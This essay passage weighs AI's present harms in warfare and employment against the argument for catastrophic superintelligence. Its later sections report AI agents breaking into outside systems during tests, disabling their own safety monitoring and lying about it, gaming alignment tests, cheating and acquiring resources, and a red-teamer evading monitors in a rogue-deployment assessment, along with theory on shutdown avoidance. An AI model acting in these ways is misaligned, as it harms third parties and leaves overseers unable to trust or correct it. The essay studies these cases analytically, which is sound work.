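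AI is certainly in use in this war, but it is hard to tell how often it causes a strike on the wrong target. A tracker can lose a vehicle behind smoke and lock onto something similar, and the explosion then destroys the drone's computer and anything it recorded. Human control does not reliably protect civilians either. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians around the city of Kherson were crimes against humanity. The pilots could see whom they were attacking on live video and intended the harm, so slower decisions would not have helped.

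### Can AI make attacks more precise?

Terminal guidance can help a weapon land precisely where its operators aimed it, but protecting civilians also depends on the operators choosing the right target. In Minab, the missiles appear to have landed where planners sent them.

The strongest military case for AI is that it could help choose the right target. Software could compare thousands of old database entries with the latest satellite pictures before every strike, which analysts cannot do the night before a war. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to check entries automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person for review. A check like that might well have found the Minab school. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm who co-wrote *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski,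 2022), told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". AI could help people catch those assumptions. But Lewis warned that AI that only copies what militaries already do can speed up the same errors, and said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm.

There is little evidence that AI has already made attacks more precise. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. Newer versions may well do better. Even a tool with those scores could be useful if analysts checked everything it found, since it can search far more video than they can.

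*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or improved accuracy. In one of its cases, the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and tore an arm off a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Maven seems to have detected the vehicle correctly, but that could not establish who was inside.

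In 2024, a Central Command official said Maven had helped find the targets of strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

These cases show that AI-assisted strikes can hurt civilians, but not whether AI makes that harm more likely. A rise in civilian deaths after Maven's arrival would not prove that Maven caused it, because the number of strikes may have risen or the fighting may have moved into cities. A fair test would compare civilian deaths per strike, with and without AI, for similar targets. That would require investigating strikes afterwards, and the Pentagon has cut its civilian-harm staff by roughly 90%, according to Erfan.

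Greater accuracy could still leave more civilians dead if it led to many more attacks. Suppose AI halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, from 2% to 1%, and lets an air force carry out 300 strikes instead of 100. Wrong strikes would rise from two to three. An air force might accept this if the extra strikes ended the war sooner, but the Iran campaign is a discouraging example. By July the American commander was reportedly telling Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

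### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI can also contribute to a military crisis before anyone draws up a list of targets. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began making plans in response, but the report was false, and the military had used AI for it, according to the CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The story's sources described the episode as a close call.

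How far the AI was at fault depends on where the false claim came from. A language model can invent a plausible detail to fill a gap in its material, or summarise a rumour as confidently as an established fact. If the model invented the cargo, a slower process would probably have stopped the report before it spread, because an analyst checking the original intelligence would soon have found no source for it. Slower work might not have been enough if a human informant had supplied the story. Before the 2003 invasion, American agencies spent months on the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and they were wrong.

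Nobody is known to have died because of the report, so a count of present harms would leave it out. But the possible harm was far greater than in Minab, because an attack on a Chinese ship could have started a conflict between two nuclear powers.

### How language models behave in simulated crises

Commanders who receive a report like that may soon ask a language model how to respond. Researchers have tested how such models handle a crisis by having them play national leaders in war games.

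In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield, but full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave in or withdrew. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

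An earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), simulated eight imaginary countries choosing from 27 actions over 14 days. In each run, the same model controlled all eight countries. All five models tested tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended with the use of nuclear weapons. The tendency to escalate persisted in Payne's study, which used much more capable models.

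Neither experiment had human players, so neither shows that people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on much of the broad approach but differed significantly in particular actions. Some of the differences depended on which model was playing and how the researchers had set up its task.

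A model may also treat a war game as fiction, in which using a nuclear weapon kills nobody. That makes Payne's 95% a poor estimate of what would happen in a real crisis, where people would also have to carry out the decision. The study is better evidence of how much a model's advice can change with circumstances. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply under a deadline. A military that tested it only in open-ended games could have concluded it was a cautious adviser.

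## How much harm is AI doing to jobs and incomes?

AI affects work through millions of separate decisions by employers and customers, unlike surveillance and war, where an official acts against a particular person or place. Its effect can be large in one occupation while total employment barely changes, so national figures can look good even when some workers are struggling.

### How one occupation can shrink while total employment holds up

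Suppose an insurer employs 100 clerks to process claims, and new software does half the work on each claim. Fifty clerks could then handle the same number of claims. If the insurer cuts its prices and 20% more people buy insurance, it needs 60 clerks, so 40 jobs disappear. If the number of customers doubled instead, it would still need all 100.

New jobs elsewhere can offset the 40 lost. Customers who pay less for insurance spend the difference on other things, and the firms that sell those things need staff. The insurer may also create new work, such as hearing appeals from people whose claims the software refused. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises a framework by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, in which automation has a displacement effect, because machines take over tasks, and a productivity effect, because higher output and new tasks raise the demand for labour. New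 tasks have mattered a great deal in the long run, and most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

The two effects may not balance, and the people who lose work may not be the ones who benefit. The restaurant that hires because insurance got cheaper may be in another city, and it may not hire a 55-year-old claims clerk. Acemoglu and Restrepo later estimated that, in American local labour markets, one additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

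### The American labour market in late 2026

US unemployment fell to a low 4.0% in November 2026, partly because the workforce shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). People who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Hourly pay had risen 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so an hour's work bought slightly less than before. These figures rule out mass unemployment today, but they do not show how much AI has affected hiring and pay.

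Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. They also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres had risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the wider trend in construction. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoff count leaves out jobs that companies chose not to fill, while the construction figure is an estimate of growth above a trend, and those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

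Goldman's model put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. That is 132,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of American workers. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in August the bank called the effects "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". The main industries affected are marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology sector.

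### Why layoffs blamed on AI are a weak measure

The layoff count depends on what companies choose to tell the public. An executive explaining job cuts may cite AI rather than falling sales, and outsiders can rarely check the real reason.

The monthly figures also vary widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, records the reasons employers give for the cuts they announce. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October, according to Lichtenberg. In November they announced 75,321 cuts in total (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026) and blamed AI for 28% of them, or about 21,000 (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). A 30-fold fall between May and October and a 16-fold rise the next month are too large to reflect changes in AI's ability to replace people. Some of the November announcements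 came from consumer-goods makers and insurers describing long-term plans, so the count includes jobs that people still hold.

AI can also lead to layoffs without doing the work of the people laid off. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, has pointed out that companies are taking money from those roles to pay for AI. These layoffs are a real effect of AI, but they result from spending on it and might reverse if the spending stopped.

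Counts of layoffs attributed to AI can be too high, because companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. They also miss companies that stop hiring without laying anyone off. This second problem is probably more serious, since the best studies find AI's effect mainly in hiring.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most closely watched evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for other firms. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, then tracked employment in each group by age.

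Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. An exposed occupation that had 100 young workers would now have 89, instead of the 110 it would have if it had grown like the less exposed ones, a shortfall of 19%. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than before, so the shortfall came from employers hiring fewer people. It was largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

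Across all ages, the same study found no widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall. Base pay showed little difference by age or exposure, so it is hard to attribute the recent fall in real wages to AI. However, the pay data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the most exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give reasons for doubt. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation cuts the estimate from 18% to 9%. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. A large government survey shows a gap of only about 2 percentage points between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two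 sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, so the finding looks more reliable for office work than for the economy as a whole.

*Looking for the Ladder*, by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, makes the most detailed case against blaming AI. It shows that job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had begun raising interest rates sharply that March, and technology and finance firms are sensitive to the cost of borrowing. Few large companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months of its release.

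They also explain why a general hiring freeze can look like a cut aimed at young workers. If an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year, the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

Google sells AI, but the argument also has independent support. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) used public data to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, in exposed and other industries. By this measure, employment of young workers in exposed industries has recently fallen by about 16% in relative terms. It fell by about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession, when language models could not have been the cause.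 In those downturns, however, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, whereas this time they apparently have not.

Interest rates are a weaker explanation now than they were in 2022. The gap grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, long after rates had peaked, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the gap. Remote work is another possible explanation, because it makes junior staff harder to train. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research that found remote work a better explanation than AI, but the two are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home are mostly the ones AI can help with.

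Comparing firms that adopted AI at different times, for reasons unrelated to their hiring, gives better evidence of AI's effect on jobs. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) makes such a comparison among 5,414 large companies that already used GitHub, a platform for storing and managing code. Each company reviewed its contract on a schedule fixed before GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, existed. Buying Copilot was easier during a review, so companies that happened to have an early review tended to adopt it earlier. A year after their review, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs.

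Among companies that adopted Copilot because of when their review dates fell, technical hiring fell by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. Departures did not rise, so a count of layoffs would not have shown the effect. Review dates made no difference to technical hiring before Copilot's launch, or to the hiring of accountants afterwards, as one would expect if Copilot caused the drop.

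Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but a company selling Copilot is unlikely to want this result. The study is weak evidence about total employment, since people whom these companies turned away may have found work at smaller ones. It also attributes at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 to wider economic conditions. So Iscenko and Curto Millet seem to be right about much of the decline, but wrong if they mean that AI explains almost none of it. AI has very probably reduced junior hiring in software, and perhaps in other office jobs. The 19% figure probably overstates AI's effect on young workers nationally, but the Copilot data end in June 2025, and coding tools have since become much more capable.

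Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. A detailed Danish study cited by Iscenko and Curto Millet found that AI had no effect on earnings or hours. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that youth unemployment has risen in eight of eleven world regions since 2023, but also that the European Central Bank does not think there is enough evidence yet to attribute the pattern to AI.

### How lost jobs compare with surveillance and war

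Someone who loses a job can usually find another, and a government can replace part of the lost income in the meantime. Automation also produces gains, such as cheaper services, that a government could use to compensate the people it harms. Nobody can do anything comparable for the children killed in Minab, and a wrongful arrest creates no gains that could fund compensation.

But recovery after a layoff is often slow and incomplete. Goldman's Pierfrancesco Mei found that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other laid-off workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). In earlier waves of automation, displaced workers' earnings grew more slowly for years, though young, urban and college-educated workers lost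 about half as much over a decade as others. Older workers are less likely to find new work after layoffs of any kind. Among long-serving workers who lost jobs from 2023 to 2025, 73% of those aged 25 to 54 were working again by January 2026, compared with 57% of those aged 55 to 64.

Those figures leave out young people who never got a first job, and severance pay and retraining schemes are unlikely to reach them. They may start their careers later or in a different field, or they may miss the training that would have made them experienced workers.

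Far more people depend on a wage than will ever live near a military target or face arrest because of a scan. Ranking present harms by the number of people affected would therefore put harm to jobs near the top, while ranking them by severity or permanence would put it below wrongful detention and death. People who want to prioritize present harms also have to choose between these criteria.

### If AI could do most work

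The harm could become much larger. Goldman's Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, or about 15 million Americans, over a decade (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Spread evenly, that would be 1.5 million people a year. American employers already displace about 2.5 million a year for all reasons, so the losses would be heavy but would not amount to a collapse in employment.

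Briggs expects job losses from AI to come unevenly over time. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, has held steady in good times and dropped sharply in recessions, without recovering afterward. If AI follows that pattern, low unemployment in 2026 is only mildly reassuring, because many of the losses would come together in the next downturn, when other jobs are hardest to find.

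Some forecasts go well beyond this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, according to a headline cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The forecasts of superintelligence by about 2028 imply even greater job losses, since such a system could do nearly all office work.

In October 2025, Goldman's US economists said they were "skeptical of the boldest claims" about technology causing mass unemployment, as Lichtenberg recalls. History supports their skepticism, since in past waves of automation people moved to tasks that machines could not do, and real wages eventually rose. Adoption also takes time, and only a quarter of American workplaces use AI, according to the Census Bureau's survey.

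The disagreement is over whether people will still be better than machines at the new tasks. In the insurance example, the displaced clerks could move to hearing appeals because the software could not do that job. If AI can learn each new task sooner and more cheaply than a person, new tasks will no longer create much work for people, and history is a poor guide. Physical and personal work might take longer to automate, but millions of former office workers competing for it would push down its pay.

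Mass unemployment of this kind is not happening now, and the case for expecting it rests on much the same forecasts of AI capability as the case for superintelligence risk. It is therefore inconsistent to dismiss those forecasts when discussing extinction but rely on them when discussing jobs. A society with such capable AI would probably be rich enough to compensate everyone, but workers whom employers no longer needed would have less power to demand it.

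## How strong is the case that superintelligence could be catastrophic?

Even if forecasts of AI that can do nearly all office work are correct, such a system might simply do as people ask. The case for superintelligence risk therefore needs several further claims, and people who accept one often reject the next.

### The argument in five premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote one of the most careful versions of the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out in six premises before criticising it. One of the six is that people will have strong incentives to build very powerful AI, which is hard to dispute while several companies are racing to do so. The others come to roughly these five:

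| Premise | Why the argument needs it |
|---|---|
| AI will far exceed human ability | Otherwise people could outwit or overpower a hostile system |
| Its makers cannot reliably set or verify its goals | Otherwise they could give it goals they approve of, or catch a bad one before using it |
| Many goals give it reason to seek power and resist correction | Otherwise a flawed goal would make a bad product, but not an opponent |
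| It could succeed | Otherwise people would stop it and learn from the attempt |
| The loss would be permanent | Otherwise later generations could recover |

All five premises have to hold, so moderate doubts add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, arrives at a 33% chance of catastrophe. Someone who gives each 50% arrives at 3%. People can easily get too low a number if they forget to assume the earlier premises. For example, they should estimate the chance of a takeover by an AI that far exceeds human ability and is trying to take over, not by one picked at random, which would probably fail.

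In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) wrote at the end of November 2025 that nobody had observed any of the phenomena the argument for catastrophe requires: sustained recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly building better AI), autonomous strategic awareness, and intractable lethal misalignment. A year later, his claim holds up better for some of these than for others.

### Will AI far exceed human ability?

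By the spring of 2026, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which an AI would need in order to escape human control.

The main reason to expect much more capable systems soon is the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. That loop requires both fast coding and what researchers call taste, the skill of deciding which experiments are worth running and what their results mean.

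*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of that skill on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every attempt, did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard for comparison.

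The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so if the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a given score, the model needed about 17. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, in what they call a naive substitution, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

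A trend fitted to less than a year of data can't support much extrapolation. The interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, so another year of the same trend could multiply efficiency by anything from about 5 to about 130. Models reach good answers much sooner than they did a year ago, but their final scores, regardless of how long they took to reach them, showed no acceleration and doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

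The problems also gave quick, clear feedback, unlike much research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a less clear-cut kind of judgement by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers. The researchers' preferences may not always be right, but the result suggests that humans are still better than models at choosing what to work on.

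Evidence from inside the companies is more direct but harder to check. METR spent months examining Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace rising further. Its staff had not expected substantial acceleration, so they were not just confirming their prior beliefs. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.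 Mowshowitz concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump in the spring and otherwise no change of pace.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own research, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The laboratory's internal measure of capability had climbed steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

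Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI might be doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress steady. The situation may also have changed within a few weeks, or an executive may have described his products too favorably. The October figures deserve more weight than an interview remark, and they are a reason not to assume that Anthropic's acceleration is happening everywhere.

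The work that people still do also limits how fast the self-improvement loop can run. If they had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could go at most ten times faster, however quick the AI became. Claude leads 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic, according to a figure quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. So the sustained, autonomous self-improvement El Louadi had in mind has still not appeared. But he also wrote that capability was rising with no sign of acceleration and that every major breakthrough in AI design had come from human teams. The first observation no longer holds, at least at Anthropic, and AI now plays a substantial part in the research.

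### "AI as Normal Technology"

Faster progress in AI laboratories may matter less than it seems. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and adopting those products. They argue that each stage limits how fast AI can affect society, so a sudden advance in methods would not transform it immediately.

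Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is an incoherent idea. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it is today, but with people and organisations still in control and a growing share of jobs devoted to supervising it. In their view, a firm would try a new system on small jobs, see how it fails, and trust it with more as it proves reliable. Keeping control would then not require a technical breakthrough or drastic laws. They warn that drastic measures aimed at an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

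The slow spread of AI through American workplaces fits their account. But an AI laboratory can put a new model to work on research as soon as training finishes, so slow adoption by hospitals and insurers doesn't slow its use of AI to develop better AI. A dangerous system might also need access only to its developer's computers, not to the whole economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to estimate probabilities. Someone could accept their median and still think there was a one-in-ten chance of something far worse. Their essay is therefore a better argument against treating catastrophe as the default, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, than against taking it seriously.

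### Can developers set an AI's goals, or verify them?

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding good behaviour rather than writing a goal into it, and hope that it learns what they meant. This can fail because the reward is slightly wrong, as it was for the agent that went in circles collecting points in a racing game. It can also fail when the reward is right but the training is too narrow. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

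These were simple systems in toy worlds, but in 2026 much more capable ones caused trouble in the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a testing partner had connected them to the internet by mistake. The cases are ambiguous because a model that believes it is in a simulation may not think it is harming anyone.

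A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is harder to excuse in that way, because AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the testers had switched off safeguards that protect the released models and had set the model a hacking task. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts from tests and training and found no other cases as severe as the original four, though most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

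Anthropic told Congress that incidents of this kind were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", a statement it later walked back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Those model traits are misalignment in the plain sense, since nobody at Anthropic wanted a model that would break into a stranger's computer to finish an exercise.

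OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Days later, OpenAI described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

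Verifying goals is harder still. In August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and only to a lesser degree because safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

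Part of the difficulty is that a model able to tell a test from real use can behave well only in the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment test reflects good goals or a model that has learned in training to game such tests. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control.

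Thorstad doubts that any of this is the kind of misalignment the argument needs. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't kill anyone. He also thinks language models have made crude errors about goals less likely, because they understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why that would be wrong.

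However, a model that can explain good behaviour in conversation may still act badly when it is working alone on a hard task and breaking a rule would help. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or appear to finish it. The 2026 evidence therefore supports the premise that developers cannot reliably set or verify models' goals. But Thorstad is right that the faults so far are small compared with wanting, or being willing to accept, the end of human control.

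### Would a misaligned AI seek power?

The idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off is known as instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded from it that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such things. Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's statement of the idea, and says that the argument for catastrophe needs a third, much stronger one:

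1. Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would actually pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

He accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Only the claim about humanity losing control leads to catastrophe, and he thinks its defenders have mostly argued for weaker claims.

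Some researchers have tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence mathematically. Suppose an agent can let itself be shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If someone assigned ten different values to the ten outcomes at random, the shutdown outcome would have the highest value only one time in ten. The agent would therefore do better by staying on under most possible goals, because that leaves it more outcomes to choose from.

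Turner and colleagues generalised this idea in 2021. They defined the power of a position *s* as

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s)-R(s)\big]$$

Here *R(s)* is the reward for being in that position now, and *V\*(s)* is the total reward the agent could collect from there by always acting optimally. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and 𝔼 averages over the rewards the agent might have. Power is how well an agent can expect to do from a position before its goals are known. Turner and colleagues proved that if one position offers all the options of another, apart from a change of labels, it has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards. Under similar conditions, the best action tends to be moving towards more options.

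Thorstad objects that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and an agent can want to stay on without wanting to rule anyone. Thorstad also argues that the result depends on how we count outcomes. If we replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, in which the agent can only count sheep in different ways, the same theorem implies that most agents would enter the network and never leave. Either adding such a network is an absurdly easy fix for the danger, or counting outcomes is a poor guide to what an intelligent agent would do.

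Thorstad's last objection, that developers do not pick an AI's values at random, seems the most damaging. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and swapping the two numbers would make him a robber. That doesn't mean he narrowly avoided becoming one, because his upbringing and his ability to learn made his actual values likely. Predicting what values training will give an AI therefore requires evidence about training, which the mathematics cannot provide.

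In one respect, though, Thorstad demands more proof than the argument requires. He looks for proof that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic power, whereas Carlsmith's premise is that some misaligned systems would. If one superintelligence could take over permanently, it would not matter that most others were harmless, unless they could stop it.

In its report on the spring of 2026, METR said it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. The agents' bad behaviour was aimed at completing the task at hand. Yudkowsky and colleagues relay an account by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel of behaviour that went further that summer. According to Patel, groups of OpenAI's agents coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquired resources and internet access, investigated their own mortality, and appointed leaders, and some agents sacrificed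 themselves for the group.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason to favor the most alarming reading of these events. But if the account is even roughly right, El Louadi's statement that nobody had observed autonomous strategic awareness is out of date. The agents seem to have sought resources to complete their tasks, which is a small-scale example of what instrumental convergence predicts. Nobody has shown that they would have kept going until people lost control, and that step is still the weakest in the argument.

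### Could it succeed?

Many examples of AI agents misbehaving do not show that any of them could take over. An agent needs only a short time without effective supervision to cheat on a task, but to take over, agents would have to run in large numbers, hide from people looking for them, and survive a determined attempt to switch them off.

Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a very small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

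The companies' defences were uneven. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a hostile AI and got past its monitoring with modest effort. But Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost at once if it had also been reading the researcher's notes, as it can read a model's written reasoning. METR expected larger and sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

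No public evidence shows that any AI in 2026 could take over. By the summer, AI agents had reached the internet and attacked other companies, but people shut them down. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

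Unreleased models are harder to judge. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It described these models as far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Their fears are some evidence of danger, since these employees have seen things that outsiders have not. But a news report of their beliefs does not measure what the models can do, and a model that is hard to contain in a test may still be far from able to defeat everyone trying to stop it.

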